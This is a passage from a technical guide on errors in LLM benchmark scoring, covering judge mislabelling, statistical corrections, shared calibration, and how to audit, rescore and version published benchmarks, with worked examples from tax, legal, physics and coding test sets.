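Results for the other 24 models changed little, and several of their differences grew slightly. FANAR and Aya-Expanse tend to write long, hedged answers, which the judge often mistook for refusals. These mistakes caused most of FANAR's apparent effect but are barely visible in the average across models.

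This was the judge's error, because it was supposed to identify responses that declined to give a value on the scale but misapplied that definition to responses that gave one. Some of the answers were arguable, such as a refusal followed by a hypothetical value, which a different definition might count as a refusal. A specification that wrongly failed one model's usual style of answer would have the same effect on the scores.

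The formula also shows that, if the relabelled figures are roughly right, the judge mislabelled FANAR's answers to sensitive questions more often than its answers to harmless ones. Equal error rates can only shrink a gap, but the judge's errors widened this one from 1.9 points to 20.5. The reviewers read only answers the judge had labelled as refusals, so their check can't show how many real refusals the judge missed.

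### Sharing one calibration set between models

Human labels are expensive, so an author may want to estimate a and b on one model's responses and use them for every other model. This works with the Rogan–Gladen correction if a and b are the same for all the models. Suppose the author calibrates on an older assistant that is right 75% of the time and scores 64.1%, then tests the new one, which scores 75.4%. The correction still gives the correct figure of 90%, because it doesn't depend on how often the older assistant was right. PPI would add the older assistant's shortfall of 10.9 points to the new one's score and estimate 86.3%. Lee and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods in simulations.

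When two models have different error rates, correcting both scores with the same rate can make the comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. In the example where A scores 72% and B scores 80.75%, correcting both with B's false-fail rate gives 75.8% for A and 85% for B, which increases B's false lead from 8.75 to 9.2 points. Using A's rate for both gives B an impossible score of 101%.

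Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from such a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J. The paper reports a severe case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
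| Raw scores from the judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result more extreme, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. PPI++ with separate labels for each model identified the better model but overestimated its lead. The "true" difference presumably comes from the benchmark's own answer key, so errors in that key would affect every row.

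The problem was clear in the calibration data, where J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. But a shared correction can mislead even when the interval for that difference includes zero. This happened on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

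Comparing J alone can also miss a serious mismatch between models. If an evaluation has a = 20% and b = 5% for one model, and a = 5% and b = 20% for another, J is 0.75 for both. But if both models are right 90% of the time, the first scores 72.5% and the second 87.5%. An author who wants to share a calibration set across models should therefore compare a and b separately, which still requires some labels for every model.

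### Why more test cases don't help

Writing more cases narrows the interval around a score, but it narrows around the wrong value. For the refund assistant with a true rate of 90% and an expected score of 75.4%, the usual 95% interval would typically be:

| Test cases | Interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 56.5% to 94.3% |
| 200 | 69.4% to 81.4% |
| 2,000 | 73.5% to 77.3% |
| 20,000 | 74.8% to 76.0% |

Only the smallest test's interval contains the true 90%. Sampling error tends to shrink as the test grows, but an author who is mistaken about opened items keeps adding cases with the same wrong answer. A larger test also makes a wrong ranking look more certain. If A and B have expected scores of 72% and 80.75%, B's false lead is about 2.1 standard errors with 200 cases each and 6.5 with 2,000.

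Correcting the score with the error rates a and b fixed at slightly wrong values has the same problem. Shen and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate then disappears as the sample grows but the bias remains. An author with money for another 1,800 refund cases would do better to spend it on end-to-end labels for existing responses, or on correcting the 200 specifications and regrading the stored responses.

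## Auditing and rescoring a published benchmark

An outsider can check a benchmark that somebody else built, given its test cases, its specifications and a model's stored responses. Unlike the employee who wrote the refund cases, this auditor usually can't ask what a case was for, or change the policy behind it. The work can go in this order:

1. Read what the benchmark's authors published about where the expected answers came from and who checked them.
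2. Search for identical inputs with different expected answers, and run the scorer on responses whose correct verdict is known.
3. Have qualified people review passes as well as failures.
4. For each wrong verdict, find out whether the question, the specification or the judge caused it.
5. Correct one component at a time and rescore the stored responses. If the question itself has to change, collect new responses.
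6. Publish the corrections as a new version, with scores for both versions.

### What the authors have documented

The first step often yields little. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects public information about benchmarks and shows what is missing. Across 635 benchmarks, the median record had about three of the scheme's 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). Every record had a score, but none indicated whether the benchmark was maintained, deprecated or replaced by a newer version.

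These figures describe what an automated system could collect, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card describing how the benchmark was made. The authors' papers may contain much more. An auditor should also read the project's public list of reported problems, where a user had already pointed out that LegalBench's SARA tax scorer deletes decimal points.

Official guidance on this step is still fairly general. NIST, the US standards institute, released an initial draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, has a guide that builds on NIST AI 800-2 and links to the initial draft (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Anyone who cites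 the NIST guidance should check for a final version and state which version they used.

The international guide advises evaluators to document how a benchmark's authors built and validated it, to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The people making those judgements should not see the benchmark's answers.

### Contradictions and broken scorers

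Auditors can find some faults without an expert. If two cases have identical inputs but different expected answers, a model that always answers the same input the same way must fail one of them.

Xiao and Cai searched for such cases in PolicyGuardBench, where a model reads a policy and a summary of what a web agent did, then decides whether the agent broke the policy. The benchmark has 59,997 records. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, containing 780 records. In the test portion of the stricter of its two releases, 60 groups contain 143 of the 11,545 records. If a group has v records labelled "violation" and c labelled "no violation", a consistent model must get at least the smaller number wrong:

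unavoidable misses = Σ min(v, c) = 61

The conflicts limit accuracy to about 99.5%, so they barely affect scores. They are more useful as a warning about the other labels, because a doubtful label on an input that appears only once can't be found by looking for conflicts. Xiao and Cai didn't choose replacement labels. The summaries may omit something that decided the original labels, or the labels may be unreliable.

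An auditor can test the scorer just as easily by giving it the benchmark's own reference answers, which should all pass. Only 92 of the 96 reference answers for the SARA tax questions passed, because the scorer's formula can't accept any whole number when the correct tax is zero. Changing the format of an answer also shows that the scorer deletes decimal points, since it accepted "$2,594.87" when the reference answer was $259,487.

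The auditor should also submit responses that ought to fail. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, an agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether the budget is sufficient. Xiao and Cai wrote their own messages to the managers and ran the official scorer on them. Messages with the right totals got full marks even when they reversed all three conclusions about the budget. Changing one total by a dollar reduced the score to 0.25. No agent wrote these messages, so the test doesn't show how often the scorer gives real agents credit for wrong conclusions.

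Rerunning the program that produced the reference answers is a much weaker test, because the program repeats its own mistakes. DeonticBench supplies such programs for legal questions. Xiao and Cai ran 618 of them, and the scorer accepted every answer, but 20 of the programs contained errors. One tax program counted a dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer, yet still gave the correct exemption of $4,000.

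### Why reviewing only failures inflates the score

Expert time is expensive, so auditors are tempted to review only the failed responses. Suppose a model fails 60 of the 200 refund cases, and reviewers find that 20 of those 60 responses were acceptable. If they had also reviewed the 140 passes, they would have found 14 that were unacceptable.

| What the auditor corrects | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
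| Nothing | 140 | 70% |
| The 20 wrong failures | 160 | 80% |
| The 20 wrong failures and the 14 wrong passes | 146 | 73% |

Reviewing only failures can never lower a score. Here it overstates the model's true score by seven points, which makes the correction large when it should be small.

Reviewers can expose the problem by checking only a sample of the passes. If they check 50 random passes and reject five, they can estimate that 14 of the 140 passes are wrong, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 30. The corrected score then lies between about 65% and 77%, so they can rule out 80%.

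OpenAI selected problems in this way when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This is a serious finding, but the percentage applies only to those 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so the audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share with such tests could be much lower among the other 362, since models solve those more often. Problems whose tests are too lenient would also tend to be among the 362, because models pass them easily.

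OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, in 2026. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's two audits as evidence of further defects in coding benchmarks.

### Finding the cause of each wrong verdict

Ansari and colleagues also give the most detailed published account of what causes wrong verdicts. They tested models on six physics benchmarks and had physicists review the results. For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students assigned one of three labels to each of the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run.

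| Rejected questions | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct response rejected by the scorer | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The causes call for different repairs. PHYBench mostly needs a better scorer. Its scoring program once gave no marks to the answer P/(3√6) for a rope tension because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. HLE-Physics, the physics part of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, has few correct answers marked wrong in this way and mostly needs better questions and reference answers.

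Reviewers labelled only 12 of the 250 questions "model error", but the model may also have failed some of the other 238, because reviewers had to choose the first label whenever a question was faulty, even if the response was wrong too. One question from PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving any distance or time. The model correctly replied that nobody could determine this, but a wild guess would have received the same label.

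Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different labels for 56 (29%). A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In 34 cases, the two reviewers disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the scorer. In the other 22, one blamed the model and the other didn't. All the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them agree more often.

A single label also hides faults that occur together. In one RuleArena Tax case, the reference answer was a refund of $16,552, which Xiao and Cai corrected to $16,387. The model's final sentence gave $16,387, but the scorer had extracted "$0" from an earlier sentence about tax owed, so it rejected the response under either reference. An auditor who corrected only the reference would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

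It is therefore better to check four things separately for each case: whether the question contains what the model needs, whether the specification follows from the question, whether the judge read and applied the specification correctly, and whether the response is acceptable. The last check determines what the verdict should have been, and the other three show what to repair.

### Rescoring the same responses

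Once the auditor knows the cause, they can measure its effect with fixed-output rescoring, which means grading the same stored responses again after correcting only the specification or only the scorer. Any change in the score must then come from the correction, whereas new responses would also vary by chance.

Xiao and Cai audited and rescored two tax benchmarks, using one stored response per model and question. For RuleArena Tax, they restored the missing rule that a negative subtotal counts as zero, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. For SARA, they kept the reference answers and repaired the scorer.

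| Accepted responses | RuleArena Tax, before | RuleArena Tax, after | SARA, before | SARA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 | 224 | 8 of 96 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 of 300 | 261 | 9 of 96 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 | 220 | 8 of 96 | 88 |

Rescoring cut Haiku's lead over Gemma on RuleArena Tax from 14 cases to four. Gemma gained 25 cases and lost none, while Haiku gained 16 and lost one. The faulty references had therefore lowered Gemma's score more than Haiku's, although with a single response per question, even a 14-case lead could be due to chance.

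A review of the responses supports the correction. Of the 61 that newly passed, 48 applied the zero rule explicitly and the other 13 reached a subtotal of zero without explaining how. The one that newly failed had matched the old reference by accident, because it treated the child tax credit differently.

The corrected references may still contain errors. All 300 calculations enter zero for a value that the supplied forms leave out, and 21 cases use a rule about low earnings that the forms don't fully state. Some accepted responses also contain mistakes. In one, Gemma added five tax credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841, but either sum reduced the subtotal to zero. The new scores are better than the old ones, but they don't measure how many tax returns a model would complete correctly.

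The SARA result is the clearest evidence that a score can carry almost no information about a model. Keeping the decimal point accounts for 229 of the 241 verdicts that changed, and accepting an answer of zero when zero is correct accounts for the other 12. Luna also moved from narrowly first to last, but the corrected scores are too close together to support a ranking.

Corrections can also lower scores. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, leaves a question out of the average if the model's answer is missing, so a model can raise its average by not answering. Xiao and Cai asked for answers in a fixed format, and Gemma failed to produce a valid one for 53 of the 285 questions. Counting these as zero lowered its score from 58.0% to 47.2%. Haiku had answered every question and stayed at 58.6%, so its lead over Gemma grew from 0.6 to 11.4 points.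 The benchmark's rules should state whether a formatting failure counts as a wrong answer.

### When the models have to answer again

Rescoring works only if the model saw the same question that the corrected benchmark asks.

| What the auditor changes | Can the stored responses be rescored? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Yes | The zero rule in RuleArena Tax |
| The scorer | Yes | The decimal point in SARA |
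| The information given to the model | No | Tax rates missing from a legal question |
| What the question asks for | No | "Find the lowest total cost" added to a baggage question |
| The policy | No | A new rule for choosing between two penalties |

In another LegalBench task, the model has to decide whether Alice owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code, but the excerpt stops just before the tax rates. A model that answers wrongly may be unable to apply the section, or may not remember the rates. Adding the rates to the excerpt makes the task a fair test of applying a rule. The stored responses can't show how the model would have used the rates, because they were missing from the excerpt it was given.

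The baggage question in RuleArena Airline doesn't specify which bags receive a free allowance, so the total can be $1,019 or $949. The auditor can add that the customer wants the lowest cost, but then the models have to answer again. Accepting every total that the rules allow keeps the stored responses usable.

An experiment by Xiao and Cai shows how much a faulty input can matter. The OpenExempt benchmark tests models on bankruptcy law, and some of its questions supply intermediate results as already solved, though some of these results are too low. Xiao and Cai wrote a simplified question about how much property creditors could take and asked three versions of it for 69 cases.

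| Accepted answers out of 69 | Original intermediate results | Corrected results | No intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Haiku lost 19 cases with the original results and none when it had to work everything out itself. In most of the 19, trusting the low figures would change the final answer. Gemma did slightly worse with the corrected results than with the original ones, but this could be chance because each model answered each version only once. Correcting the final reference answers could not have shown how well Haiku would do with a sound question.

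### How much to trust the corrected physics scores

Ansari and colleagues changed or removed many questions, so they had the models answer again. The scores below are for GPT-5.6-Sol and average four attempts per question, except the original CritPt score, which averages five.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
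| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives the cleanest estimate of how much faulty questions and answers lowered the model's score. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had passed, which avoids the bias of looking only at failures. They repaired 29 questions and removed one, and the model's score rose by 26 points. The same judge graded the responses before and after, so a change of judge can't explain the increase. Removing one question can't explain much of it. The model passed 122 of its 200 original attempts (61%), so even if it had failed all four attempts at the removed question, its score without that question would have been 122 / 196, or 62.2%. At least 25 of the 26 points must come from the repairs and from chance differences between the two sets of responses.

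Reviewers were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, but only one person reviewed each question. A repair can also make a question easier by adding a hint along with the missing assumption. Ansari and colleagues think their repairs don't simplify the physics. An independent reviewer could test this by comparing the original and repaired questions.

HLE-Physics is much harder to interpret. The reviewers looked only at the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 they considered faulty. Nobody reviewed the other 104. The model had originally passed 382 of 808 attempts. If it had failed all its attempts on the 86 removed questions, removing them alone would have given 382 / 464, or 82.3%, which is higher than the corrected score of 78.7%. Deleting failed questions could therefore account for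 the whole increase, whether or not the questions were faulty.

Many of the 86 removed questions probably were faulty, since reviewers gave specific reasons, such as a reference answer of −√2 that should have been 2 − √2. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved a removed question correctly, so the removed questions were not simply too hard for it. But the corrected score doesn't measure the effect of the faults. Repairing the questions and keeping them in the set would have measured that. The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because its failures determined which questions were removed. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.25 to 3.0 points.

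CritPt's score rose the most, by 55 points, but faulty questions explain little of the increase. The original score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and covers all 70 questions. Ansari and colleagues had experts for only 56 of them. On those 56, the model scored 82.6% before any repairs and 87.5% after the experts repaired 19 questions and removed two.

Leaving out 14 questions could have raised the original score to 40.4% at most, even if the model had failed all of them. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from differences in how the two groups ran and graded the test. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so their reviewers derived new ones and were allowed to use AI tools. In their runs, the model also had tools, and it generated new responses. The higher score is closer to the truth if the official solutions contain many errors,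 but it is too high if the new solutions share mistakes with the model. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two sets of solutions could settle this.

Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The similar result is reassuring, but Anthropic used a different model, judge and set of questions, so we can't tell from its result how much of the increase comes from each change.

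### Publishing the new version

A corrected benchmark needs a new version number so that people don't compare scores from different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, released a second version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier originally had 50 problems and now has 43. A newer model's score on the 43 isn't directly comparable with an older model's score on the 50. To compare the two models, someone has to test the older one on the new version or rescore its stored responses to the questions that haven't changed.

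Xiao and Cai keep the original reference answers next to the revised ones in their collection, so anyone can calculate both scores. They also distinguish between corrections supported by the evidence, corrections that depend on an unverified assumption, and unresolved conflicts. An auditor shouldn't give an unresolved case a new answer just to complete the set. An auditor who removes the case should report the number of cases before and after.

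The international guide recommends that evaluators who refine a test over several rounds record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This record also protects the auditor, since a reader can reverse any change they disagree with.

### Mistakes made during audits

Auditors' programs and judgements can also be wrong, and a wrong correction can look as plausible as a wrong benchmark. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded five kinds of fault in their own audit, which covered five safety benchmarks and two fairly small models. They altered the wording or the meaning of test items and checked whether the scores changed only when they should.

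| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| The alteration never reached the model | The scoring program ignored new answer labels, so on two benchmarks every prompt that should have had them was unchanged |
| The program couldn't read the responses | It found an answer in only 44% of one model's responses and counted the rest as wrong |
| The scoring departed from the benchmark's rules | One model scored 99% on a bias test, which looked like fairness. The program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice |
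| The error margins ignored matched pairs | The program resampled original and altered items separately, although each altered item belongs to one original |
| The score had two opposite meanings | A model didn't change its answers when the demographic group changed. This could mean that it was fair or that the test had failed |

Li and colleagues introduced a second scoring bug while fixing the first. The new scorer compared the probabilities of two possible labels, but had access to only the 50 most likely words. Usually neither label was among them, and the scorer then chose the more common label. As a result, rewording the items appeared to have no effect. They noticed the bug only when they looked at the probabilities behind the scores.

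This was a single case study, and its audits tested how changing items affects scores, not whether the reference answers were right. A faulty repair is a danger in rescoring too. If Xiao and Cai had repaired only the decimal point in the SARA scorer, it would have accepted $0.10 for a tax of zero and rejected the correct answer. Before using a repaired scorer, an auditor should run it on responses with known verdicts, including the one that revealed the original fault.

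Faulty judgement is harder to detect. Language models did most of the reading in the audit by Xiao and Cai, and no human expert ruled on the findings. The models that reviewed proposed repairs could see the proposals, which may have influenced their reviews. These limitations hardly affect the findings about the zero rule, the decimal point or the identical inputs, which anyone can reproduce by running a program, but they matter more for readings of a policy. In one ConditionalQA case, Xiao and Cai rejected a proposal to change the answer from "yes" to "no". The proposal was based on reading a requirement that a court appoint a deputy as a ban on appointing the proposed person.

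Even a careful audit can have unexplained differences between runs. In the run that selected PRISM-Physics questions for review, GPT-5.6-Sol had one attempt at each of 100 questions and passed 26. In the run that produced the "before" score, it had four attempts at each question but passed only 24 at least once. Ansari and colleagues mention that the two runs followed different rules, but they don't explain why the model passed fewer questions with more attempts.

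Li and colleagues propose that auditors publish a log with eight entries for each fault:

1. an identifier and the kind of fault
2. the date and how somebody found it
3. the models and benchmarks it affected
4. what a reader would have seen in the wrong results
5. whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
6. the repair, with a test that fails on the old program
7. the main result before and after
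8. whether the fault is now fixed, disclosed but not fixed, or outside the scope of the audit

The fourth and seventh entries are essential, because without them a reader can't tell what the wrong number was or how far it moved.

### A model reporting statement

The log describes individual faults, but most readers need a short statement next to the score. The invented statement below is for an audit of the refund set and uses the 20 wrong failures and 14 wrong passes from the earlier example.

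| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Versions | Refund set 1.0, corrected as 1.1. Both have 200 cases. |
| Source of the expected actions | One employee wrote version 1.0 from the shop's refund policy. |
| Human check | Two reviewers from another branch graded all 200 stored responses from the policy alone. They saw neither the expected actions nor the verdicts. They disagreed on 11 responses, and a third reviewer settled these. |
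| Wrong verdicts | The judge failed 20 acceptable responses and passed 14 unacceptable ones. |
| Causes | Faulty specifications caused 18 of the wrong failures and 10 of the wrong passes. The judge caused the other two failures and four passes. |
| Changes | The auditor corrected 28 specifications and the judge's instructions. The policy and the customers' messages are unchanged, so the auditor rescored the stored responses. |
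| Score | 70% on version 1.0, 74% after correcting the specifications, and 73% after correcting the judge as well. The 95% interval for the last figure is about 66% to 79% and covers only the choice of cases. |
| Unresolved cases | In two cases, the right action depends on whether delivery charges count towards the $500 limit. The model passed one and failed the other, so the score could be anywhere from 72.5% to 73.5%. |
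| Faults in the audit | The first repair of the judge made it reject every reply that mentioned store credit. A test on 20 responses with known verdicts revealed this before the rescoring. |
| Materials | Both sets of expected actions, the responses, the reviewers' original answers and the log of faults are public. |

If the owner later settles the question about delivery charges by changing the policy, the result will be version 2.0, and every model will have to answer the affected cases again.
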